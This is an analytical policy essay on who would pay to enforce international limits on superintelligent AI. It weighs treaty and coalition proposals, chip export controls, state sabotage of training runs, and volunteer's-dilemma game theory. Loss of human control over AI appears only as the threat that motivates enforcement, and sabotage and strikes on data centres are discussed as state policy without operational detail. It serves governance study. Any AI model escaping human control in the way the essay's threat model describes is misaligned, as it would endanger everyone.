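# Free-riding and burden-sharing in the collective enforcement of AI limits

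## What would it take to enforce a limit on AI, and why is the cost a problem?

Governments have begun to discuss limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI. Enforcing a limit requires a way to stop states that ignore it, which means spending money, sacrificing trade and possibly losing lives. Every country is safer once a dangerous project ends, even if it did nothing to help, so each government has a reason to leave enforcement to others.

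In a hypothetical case, intelligence agencies establish that a country is training an AI system that an international agreement prohibits. Five other governments want the project stopped, and any one of them could probably stop it by cutting off the supply of chips, sabotaging the data centre through its software or bombing it. But the country will retaliate against whoever acts, using its missiles, hackers and large export trade, so each government hopes that another will act first.

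*AI restraint* is an agreed limit on, or halt to, developing the most dangerous AI systems. The systems that cause the most alarm are those at or near superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The country in the example is a *defector*, and would be one even if it had never signed anything, because a limit protects nobody if states can escape it by not joining. *Enforcement* is costly action to make a defector stop.

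Suppose that ending the project is worth 10 to each of the five governments and costs 30 in total, including the cost of retaliation. A government acting alone would pay 30 to get 10, so it does nothing. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. But if one government does not contribute and the other four pay 7.5 each, it still gets its 10 and pays nothing. This is called *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the cost to others. *Burden-sharing* is the way a group divides the cost of a common effort among those who benefit.

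If the cost falls to 8, any of the five would act alone if it were sure that nobody else would, so the problem is that each may wait for another to act. Which version fits AI depends on how frightened the five are. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) takes the hopeful view that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limit on others. That is plausible for a government that believes nobody else will enforce the limit, but less so for one that can see four others equally worried and at least as well armed.

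### Who gains when a project stops

Economists call a benefit a *public good* when everyone receives it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Safety from a runaway AI project fits this definition well. If a coalition stops the project, Portugal is protected even if it contributed nothing, and its safety does not reduce Japan's. Barnett similarly argues that catastrophically dangerous AI built in any jurisdiction would threaten the whole world.

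Safety from a dangerous AI project is largely a public good, but a few states also have their own reasons to help enforce a limit, because an AI race brings several dangers that fall on different people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, separate the risk that a rival overtakes you, the risk that the race sets off a war, and the risk that humans lose control of the AI altogether. Loss of control would harm everyone, so preventing it is close to a pure public good. Being overtaken is mostly a worry for the defector's rivals. The American and Chinese governments would each care a great deal if the other pulled far ahead, while Uruguay's would care less. War lies between these two cases because it would be worst for the belligerents and their neighbours.

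Barnett expects governments to disagree about how much risk a powerful model carries, especially one that only automates AI research. A government that declines to help may be free-riding, or it may not believe in the danger, and the other four may have trouble telling which.

### The steps of enforcement and what each one costs

States have to detect a breach before they can punish it. Barnett describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and check on one another. This monitoring costs money, but the exposure it requires is harder to accept. Governments would have to show foreigners where their chips are, perhaps including those at military sites, and might have to submit their researchers to regular interviews.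 Still, such exposure is conceivable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START arms-reduction treaties despite deep mistrust.

Monitoring can also deprive states of AI they already use. Ideally, they would keep running existing models and stop only the training of dangerous new ones. If they do not trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which gives up the economic benefit of running them. Everyone who complies bears that loss, and it grows as economies come to depend on AI.

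The next measure is export controls, under which governments forbid their firms to sell a defector chips or the machines that make them. The firms lose the sales, and the target may retaliate. In 2025, during a quarrel with Washington over tariffs and chips, China restricted its exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many other products. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that shortages of these minerals were still an American complaint in the White House summary of the two presidents' September 2026 summit. Broader sanctions on trade and banking spread the loss further and very unevenly. A country that sells the defector a fifth of its exports gives up far more than one that sells it almost nothing, though both get the same safety.

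Cyber sabotage costs little money, but few states have the skill for it, and those that carry it out risk exposure and reprisal in kind. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010 and also spread to computers in many countries that had no part in the dispute. Sabotage also tends to delay a program rather than end it, so the enforcer may have to repeat it.

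Seizure means taking the hardware, either in transit or on site. Stopping a shipment of chips may involve a dispute with the ship's flag state or the port that handled the shipment. Taking a data centre on the defector's own soil means sending troops, which is hardly less of a burden than a strike.

Barnett accepts that in extreme cases states might have to use military force, much as some have done against nuclear programmes. Those cases give an idea of the consequences. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, which had not bombed Iran. In September 2026, after a second, larger attack by the United States and Israel, Iran was asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. At the Washington summit, Trump urged Xi to raise China's output of refined petroleum to steady supplies. A defector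 rich enough to train frontier AI could very likely do more damage than Iran.

A coalition can divide some of these costs more easily than others. Governments can split expenses and reimburse each other for lost trade, but they can't take on part of a missile strike that has hit another member's capital. The states most exposed to retaliation will want substantial promises of defence or cash before they let a coalition use their airfields.

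Free-riding is dangerous because delay makes every step of enforcement harder. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the largest openly available models and fit on an ordinary portable drive. No one yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. A strike on a data centre before training ends therefore removes the threat for a time, but copies of the model may survive a later strike.

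The computing power needed for a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to estimates that Barnett cites. At the low end, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. At the high end, it would need fewer than 30, and export controls and satellites would be of little use. The upper figure may well prove too high, but even at the lower rate, a coalition that spends two years arguing over shares of the burden would end up with a limit that is harder to enforce.

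### Why chips are the main point of pressure

Advanced chips are easier to restrict than code, which crosses borders unseen, or researchers, who can move. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia and a handful of other American firms design most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of those designs. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. Together, the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could cut a defector off from nearly all new top-end supply.

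Barnett regards the narrow supply chain as an asset for enforcement that governments should protect, since a few factories are much easier to watch than thousands of buyers. Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, and the majority of it is in the United States.

The same narrowness concentrates the cost on very few. If the five governments in the example choose a chip embargo, Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American firms lose sales, while everyone benefits from the added safety. The narrowness also makes each supplier's participation hard to do without, because a memory producer that keeps selling can undo much of what the others' lost sales achieved.

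An embargo does nothing about chips the defector already owns, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile beforehand. Smuggled chips leave no formal records. Over time, the target can also build its own industry. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own supply chain. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that China is moving towards making its own chips. Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules again, extending them to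 data centres outside China where Chinese entities rent computing power.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No binding international limit on AI development exists yet, so a coalition has nothing to enforce. So far there has only been discussion, mostly between the two countries that would matter most.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, in which officials from both countries will discuss the technology's dangers and potential benefits. They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" in these documents is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, not ASI in the sense above. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council announced the same two steps in almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither text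 commits anyone to stop building anything. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Xinhua reported no such agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of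 military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Even if the agreement holds, it restricts how militaries use AI but does not limit the development of more powerful systems.

Britain has made the most ambitious current proposal. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human direction could be close, and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's official statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes agreement on four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should have reason to be confident that AI serves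 good ends. The statement sets no limit on what anyone may build and no penalty for a government that ignores violations.

Rivals could conceivably agree to a pact with penalties. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which development steps would then slow or pause. Wagman argues that restraint is rational for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back, so the pact must make cheating easy enough to detect and the penalties heavy enough to deter it. This looks workable between two rivals because each has its own motive to punish the other, but if a third country cheats, some country has to volunteer to punish it.

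A crisis might persuade some governments to pay for enforcement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. But if the crisis is a dangerous model that someone has already trained and copied, those governments will face the most expensive kind of enforcement.

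## Who would pay under the plans already proposed?

Researchers have proposed several plans for stopping a defector, which differ mostly in who would act. Rivals could sabotage each other's projects without any treaty. The United States and China could lead a treaty and police it together. Smaller countries could join forces against both of them. Governments could also hand most of the world's AI chips to an international body and keep the means to switch them off.

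### Sabotage between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to stop one another without a formal agreement. A state that races for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it finishes. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first gather information on the project, and insiders or hackers would then covertly disrupt the training run. If that failed, states would turn to open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

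Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no members, so no state can breach it. It has no budget and no penalty for states that leave enforcement to others. A state that sabotages a project pays for its own hackers and bears any retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues do try to keep that burden small. They favour covert attacks, because training runs often go wrong anyway and sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, and to build them far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. A smaller burden helps with free-riding, since a government in the earlier example would act alone if it had to at a burden of 8, but not at 30.

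According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That follows if each rival decides as though it were alone, but when several could act, each may leave the job to another. Their diagram of an American crash programme avoids this problem because it has only one possible saboteur, China. If the project were in a third country, the United States and China could both stop it, and perhaps Britain and Russia too, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. Secrecy then becomes a drawback, because a government that can't see whether another has already sabotaged the training run may wait for an attack that nobody has launched.

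They suggest measuring deterrence by the number of unpatched software flaws a state could use to cripple a major AI project. This doesn't measure whether the state would be willing to act, which is the problem in free-riding. They come closest to discussing how states would share the work when they briefly mention "joint off-switches", but they don't say who would hold them or how many states would have to agree.

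### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a much more detailed plan, with a full draft treaty. The draft puts figures on the limits that Barnett, one of its four authors, describes. It caps training runs at 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A cluster can stay outside the monitored sites only if it is no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can do nothing new unless both agree.

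Those two countries also pay the regular budget, through contributions that the Council sets. Other members contribute by declaring their chips, admitting inspectors and giving up most chip sales to outsiders. Each may face up to 20 surprise inspections a year. Some would also have to compensate private owners. According to the proposal, the American government might have to buy out chip owners under the constitutional rule on seized property.

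Enforcement starts with the Council, which can order extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, and recommend what the draft calls protective actions. Under Article XII, these include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, and except in emergencies they come after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. On credible evidence of a breach, any member "may" take such action against any state, whether or not that state has signed, but no member has to. Article I obliges each member to assist reasonable measures against outsiders or at least not to impede them, so a government can meet this duty without helping.

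Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation and not to retaliate for it. This helps a country that fears Chinese or American reprisals for bombing a third party, but it doesn't protect that country from the defector, which either never signed or is already breaking its word. The acting state must also publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security allows. Hendrycks and colleagues make sabotage less risky by hiding the saboteur, while Scher and colleagues require the enforcer to identify itself. They have a good reason, since open statements make it harder to pass off a land grab as AI safety, but the enforcer becomes easier to punish.

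The review also gives governments a reason not to strike. The Council examines every protective action and can penalise one it finds unnecessary or disproportionate, but nobody examines a failure to act. Council decisions need the consent of both members, the United States and China, so each could presumably block a finding against itself. The risk of a penalty therefore falls mainly on other governments.

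The same gap appears in intelligence work. Article X says members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous projects in countries outside the treaty. The drafters thought a duty unnecessary because superintelligence threatens every member, which gives them all a strong incentive to watch. But members who want the watching done may still prefer to leave it to others.

In an essay on countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI acknowledges that members would have to monitor even harmless outsiders, and that the expense discourages governments from joining, especially early on, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. Small countries are the most likely to hesitate, because the cost is large for their economies and they have little existing intelligence capacity. MIRI proposes that the big economies join first and do the most expensive groundwork,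 and that richer members help cover poorer members' expenses. Members would also get benefits, such as the use of the coalition's computing clusters, while outsiders would lose access to chips and their AI services would be shut out of members' markets.

Together with the draft treaty, this means that a small member owes nothing to the regular budget and has no duty to spy on outsiders, so most of the cost falls on the United States and China. That may well be workable, since they have the largest stakes in AI and very large intelligence services, and a treaty with many members that contribute little is better than one with few members. But no other state has promised to take over if either of them stops paying.

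In each precedent for force that Scher and colleagues cite, one or two countries acted and many others shared whatever safety resulted. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet together, American and British forces bombed Iraq in 1998, and Israel began the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which the United States joined nine days later.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes a more hopeful comparison to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Such alliances can also raise a lot of money. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP, far more than MIRI thinks a halt to AI would need. MIRI accepts that the threat from AI may not look as clear, as external or as beatable as an invading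 army.

These cases are good evidence that rivals can cooperate, but weaker evidence about how fairly they share the burden. Germany attacked the Soviet Union, and Japan attacked China and the United States, so none of the three could leave the fighting to others. Their shares were still very unequal. The Red Army did most of the land fighting against Germany, while American factories supplied much of the alliance. In China, the Nationalists and Communists each accused the other of saving troops for when the civil war resumed. The Holy League of 1571, which MIRI also lists, ended two years later when Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans. A forbidden training run may not involve an attack on any country, which would make it even easier for countries to hold back.

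### A coalition of middle powers

Another group of researchers has designed an agreement that can start without the United States or China. It is for middle powers, states with real economic or technological weight that cannot match those two in AI. Middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and may not survive one as independent states, so the researchers think these countries should band together and press everyone, including the superpowers, to accept monitoring of the kind that Scher and colleagues drafted.

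The agreement takes effect only once its signatories hold at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Until then, no signatory has to impose any measures or provoke another country. A government can therefore sign with less fear of being the first to cut off trade with a superpower and finding that no one has followed.

The population figure is the harder of the two to reach. The European Union and Britain produce roughly a fifth of world output but have only about 6% of the world's people. Adding India would raise the population share to about 24%. Without India, even a bloc of all the rich democracies outside the United States would have to recruit several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil. India would therefore have great bargaining power over the terms, and could ask to pay only a small share of the costs.

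Once in force, the agreement restricts exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. If a country outside the monitoring system pursues more dangerous research, members respond with targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement fixes in advance which breach triggers which response, and all members respond at the same moment, which its designers call escalating in unison. This is meant to ensure that no government has to volunteer to act, and to spread the target's retaliation across all the members.

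The first is an advance on the "may" in Article XII. The second is less secure, because the target chooses where to retaliate. If thirty countries impose an embargo at once, a superpower can still punish only the two that depend most on its market. The other members would then have to compensate those two, and each would be tempted to leave this new cost to the rest.

An early critic of the plan made nearly this objection, arguing that the United States has many ways to press middle powers and can use them on one country at a time, which makes early desertion attractive. The critic added that China has methods of its own. One of the designers called this a good point that the first version had left out for lack of time, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that desert. The designer's more basic reply was that the agreement needs governments that are thoroughly convinced of the danger.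 Leaders who think that even the best outcome of superintelligence is a single superpower dismantling their state would be hard to tempt into deserting.

Experience with such coalitions supports the critic. In *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers*, Nagy and Ping (2025) examine groupings such as the Cairns Group of farm exporters and MIKTA (Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia). They argue that unequal power, economic dependence and desertion undermine lasting cooperation, and point to the failure of coordinated responses to American tariff threats. But the stakes in those cases were export earnings, whereas the designers are counting on a fear of extinction or conquest, which might do more to hold a coalition together.

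A government convinced of the danger can still desert if it expects the coalition to survive without it. While the coalition is barely above 20%, losing one large member could make it collapse, so a convinced government has a strong reason to stay. As membership grows, each departure does less harm, which weakens that reason. The designers' counterargument is that leaving also becomes more expensive as the coalition grows, because a deserter loses trade with more of the world. Which effect is stronger would depend on how consistently the remaining members cut off a deserter that buys their goods.

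Each country's share of the burden would also change as the pressure rose. Almost any country can join an embargo, but the designers concede that a superpower which thinks superintelligence is close might accept complete isolation for a chance at total victory. For such cases, the agreement recognises a right of self-defence against very dangerous AI research, even before any attack. Only a few middle powers, most obviously Britain and France, could use that right against a superpower. The burden meant for dozens of countries would then fall on two or three, and the rest might begin to fear being dragged into their war.

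### Chips that others can switch off

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign AI deterrence builds on MAIM but tries to make stopping a project so easy that few states would have reason to hold back from helping. States would create an international organisation that gathers most of the advanced computing power into a few monitored sites and develops AI there. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power itself. Each step would need a larger vote than the one before.

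Members would also hold remote off-switches for the chips, in case the organisation failed or fell under somebody's control. The suggested threshold for using them is about 30% of members acting together, or two governments in a group of five, though it might go above 50%. The 30% figure is low so that a dangerous project's friends could not protect it by refusing to vote. As a last resort, states with the means could still unilaterally launch missile strikes on data centres, which would be in remote places to limit deaths.

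Pressing an off-switch would place almost no burden on the states that vote for it, unless the defector learns who voted and takes revenge. The main burden comes earlier, when states hand over their computing power, and it falls hardest on the United States, which has the most. The proposal would later share out computing power with more regard to population and need, which would make the American loss larger and more lasting.

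The switches would also have to be built. Scher and colleagues, who raise the idea of American and Chinese kill switches in each other's clusters, think chip controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. That estimate is for a state that tampers in secret and would face serious consequences if caught. A defector that has openly broken with everyone has less to lose by removing the switches, and then only the expensive tools remain.

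The proposal also relies on France, Britain and the European Union to bring the superpowers into the scheme. They would build a coalition, announce in advance what they would not tolerate, and back this with steps running from trade restrictions through sabotage to strikes on data centres. The two European nuclear powers would thus carry most of the risk of a confrontation meant to benefit everybody. The proposal's author doubts that France would adopt this approach before AI is doing a substantial part of AI research, and is unsure whether it would do more good than harm overall.

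### Would worried leaders pay?

Apart from the automatic sanctions in the middle-power agreement, these plans mostly rely on states choosing to act when enforcement is needed. The best reason to think they would is Barnett's argument that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably enforce the limit on others too.

A country at the frontier gives up a lot by restraining itself, and the sacrifice is wasted if someone else carries on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that the next developer might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement. If a third country then went past the limits, a president who had given up a lead in AI would have lost it without making anyone safer. Few leaders would let that happen if a modest effort could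 prevent it.

But a country can want a limit enforced without paying for it. Washington and Beijing would each give up their own project in exchange for the other doing the same. Enforcing the limit against a third country doesn't come with such an exchange, so either of them can free-ride on the other.

Self-restraint is also good evidence of worry only when it requires a sacrifice. Most countries have no frontier AI company and give up very little by signing, so their signatures are almost no evidence of whether they would accept losing a fifth of their exports or lend an airfield for a strike.

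The countries that do give something up will also differ in how worried they are. MIRI's *The Coalition* describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to give it pause. The less certain country might well halt its own projects and still leave the dangerous work to the other.

Iran shows the difference between supporting a limit and using force to uphold it. In June 2025 Britain, France and Germany were as firmly opposed to an Iranian bomb as they had been for twenty years, but they did not join the American and Israeli strikes. Later that summer they moved to bring back UN sanctions, which demanded far less of them than military action. They had legal and practical doubts about bombing, so this was not pure free-riding, although it would have been hard for outsiders to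 tell the difference.

Barnett's argument is therefore strongest where enforcement places little burden on the leaders who restrain themselves. If the United States and China have both halted and a weaker country starts a forbidden run, either could probably stop it with pressure on chip supplies or a cyberattack. Because the burden is small, one of them may act even while hoping that the other will. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few countries that refuse to have their chips tracked. The argument is weakest when the defector is a superpower, because the burden is then enormous and most of the worried governments can't do much alone.

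Barnett's analysis also shows why a slow start would matter. Barnett classes a lack of deterrence and enforcement as reversible, and in itself it is, since governments can decide to enforce limits later. But without enforcement, limits on AI research can fail. Algorithms could then keep improving, which could lead to a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett rates that last step as almost impossible to reverse.

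## When is one state's action enough, and when must all take part?

The harm a free-rider does depends on the kind of enforcement. If one government sabotages a forbidden training run and the run fails, everyone is safer, and it hardly matters that the others did nothing. If four governments stop selling chips to a defector and a fifth keeps selling, the four may have given up their sales with little effect.

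### How separate efforts add up

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to explain the difference. If everyone works on one wall, its strength may depend on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height, attackers will climb over the lowest stretch, so the smallest effort decides whether the city is safe. Economists call this a *weakest-link good*. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the largest single effort decides whether the city is safe, and its safety is a *best-shot good*. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the three cases in 1983.

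Scott Barrett, another economist, sorted the world's shared problems this way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduces Barrett's table and applies it to superintelligence. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one infected country can reinfect the rest. Slowing climate change depends on the world's total emissions. Barrett also has a mutual restraint category, for cases where the benefit comes from countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons.

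AI restraint is mutual restraint too, but enforcing it takes other kinds of effort. Sabotage and missile strikes are best-shot, because one success stops the training run for everyone. Finding a secret project is also best-shot if the agency that finds it shares the evidence. Inspection is closer to weakest-link, since one country that keeps inspectors out can shelter a project. A chip embargo is also close to weakest-link, while broad economic pressure is roughly summed, because each country that stops trading adds to the defector's losses. A coalition that escalates from an embargo to a strike therefore goes from needing nearly every country to needing only one that is willing to act.

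In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as the theory predicts. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, argues that the distinction also changes the policy advice for alliances, counter-terrorism and efforts to stop the spread of weapons.

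### Waiting for a volunteer

Barrett's table lists enforcement as not normally a problem for best-shot goods, presumably because some country usually gains enough to act alone. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, points out that such goods still tend to be undersupplied, because leaders would rather leave the burden to another country that could bear it. That tendency should be stronger when the task is stopping a defector than when it is deflecting an asteroid, because a defector can retaliate.

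Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled the problem as a game. Each of n states gains b if at least one of them acts, and any state that acts loses c, which is less than b. The states choose without knowing what the others will do. A state should act if it expects nobody else to, and wait if it expects somebody will. The game has n stable outcomes with exactly one volunteer, and each state prefers those in which another state volunteers.

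If the states are identical and can't talk, they have no way to settle on which one should act, so the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which every state acts with the same probability. A state that acts gets b − c. A state that waits gets b unless all n − 1 others wait, so if each waits with probability q, waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)). States will leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

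| Number of states | Each acts, if c/b = 0.25 | Nobody acts, if c/b = 0.25 | Each acts, if c/b = 0.8 | Nobody acts, if c/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 20% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 2% | 78% |

The two right-hand columns apply to the five governments that would each gain 10 from ending a project at a cost of 8. About three times in four, none of them acts.

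A state that knew it was the only possible enforcer would always act, but adding a second state creates a chance that nobody will. When c/b is 0.8, most of the increase comes with the second state, and two states already fail to act 64% of the time. When c/b is 0.25, two states fail only 6% of the time, and most of the increase comes as the group grows further. In both cases, the chance of inaction rises towards c/b but never exceeds it. The cost of acting matters far more than the number of states. If the cost to the five governments fell from 8 to 2.5, the chance that nobody acts would fall from 76% to 18%. This is a good argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to keep sabotage cheap and data centres exposed.

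The equilibrium is also very wasteful. On average each state ends up with b − c, the same as if it had acted for certain. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 8, that is 2 for each of the five governments, or 10 altogether. If they agreed on one volunteer, the total would be 42, and splitting the volunteer's cost equally would take only 1.6 from each. When c is small relative to b, the waste comes from too many states acting. With five states and c/b at 0.25, two or more act at once nearly half the time, and uncoordinated saboteurs in the same data centre could easily expose each other.

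Governments can look for a volunteer together, though they then have to bargain over who it will be. Asking for offers may not help much. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with group size, even if only one of those who offer has to act. Joint action is more promising, because a larger group can be more likely to act than a small one if the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as more join in. That might happen if a defector had to spread its retaliation across all the enforcers, but it can usually single out one or two.

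Governments can also wait a month, see that nobody has acted, and then act themselves. Inaction in the model would therefore often be delay in practice, which may be nearly as bad if the defector finishes training in the meantime. A single attack may also only partly succeed, as Stuxnet did, in which case a second enforcer would help.

### When one state has more reason to act

Suppose two governments would both benefit if either acted, but acting would use up a tenth of the first's benefit and half of the second's. In the equilibrium where both leave the choice to chance, the first is less likely to act, contrary to common sense. Each must wait just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so the first waits 50% of the time and the second only 10%. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) compares this to a drowning accident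 with three bystanders, where the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

Diekmann tested the prediction on 328 students at the University of Mannheim, who played for a few dollars each, and analysed the 301 who had understood the game. In pairs with these costs, 5% of the strong players waited, compared with 81% of the weak ones. This matched common sense, and both players used the strong player's advantage to work out who should act.

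The signal was much less useful in larger groups. When strong players gave up 40 points to act and weak players gave up 50, for a gain of 100, a third of strong players waited in pairs. In groups of five, 70% of strong players waited, compared with only 44% of weak players. Diekmann did not test a group of five with one overwhelmingly strong member, so the experiment does not show whether a state with far more at stake would act in a large group.

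Students playing for six dollars volunteered more often than the model predicts, though this is weak evidence about governments that face missiles. In groups of five equal players, where acting cost half of what each player gained if anyone acted, 72% waited instead of the predicted 84%. If people chose independently at that rate, nobody would act about 19% of the time, compared with the predicted 42%.

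Other models suggest that the player with the most reason to act may leave the job to another. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, let players adjust their choices over time and found that a player with fairly high costs may end up as the regular volunteer. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study attackers who need only one way in and defenders who must guard every point, much as in sabotage of a data centre. The attackers with the most at stake may leave all the effort to one with less at stake.

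The order of moves also matters. In Varian's analysis, a player who moves first can contribute nothing, knowing that another will then have to contribute, even if the other cares less and so contributes less. A great power could do the same by announcing early, and convincingly, that it will not take part in strikes. A coalition that wants its most motivated member to act should therefore ask the others to declare their positions first.

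### An embargo and its least reliable member

Suppose five countries can each sell a defector the chips it needs, and each keeps to an embargo with probability 0.9. The embargo is complete only if all five comply, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%. With ten such suppliers, the figure is 35%. For five suppliers to have a 90% chance of a complete embargo, each would have to comply about 98% of the time. These figures assume the suppliers decide independently, which is doubtful, because a government that sees foreign firms taking its own firms' customers has less reason to keep to the embargo.

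A supplier has little to gain from free-riding on an otherwise sealed embargo, since its own sales would undo the safety the embargo gives it. But it may still stay out if it doubts the others. If it thinks each of the other four is 90% reliable, it expects the embargo to hold 66% of the time with its help, so joining is worthwhile only if the lost sales come to less than 66% of what it would gain from a sealed embargo. If it thinks each is only 70% reliable, the limit falls to 24%, so the embargo can fail even when all five governments want it.

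Open commitments help when every state must take part. In Varian's weakest-link game, players who choose at the same time can settle at any level of effort from zero to the most that the least willing player will accept. If they choose in turn and can see earlier choices, they settle at the highest of those levels. Moving first gives no advantage, because no player can make up for another who does less.

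The highest level of effort still depends on the member that gains least relative to its costs, so a coalition should direct its compensation to that member. It might be a supplier country with a large export business and a sceptical government. Varian also finds that making a member pay for any failure, whatever its conduct, does not generally produce the right effort when safety depends on the weakest link. A better rule sets a standard of care and penalises only members that fall below it. For chips, the standard could be an agreed set of checks on buyers and resellers.

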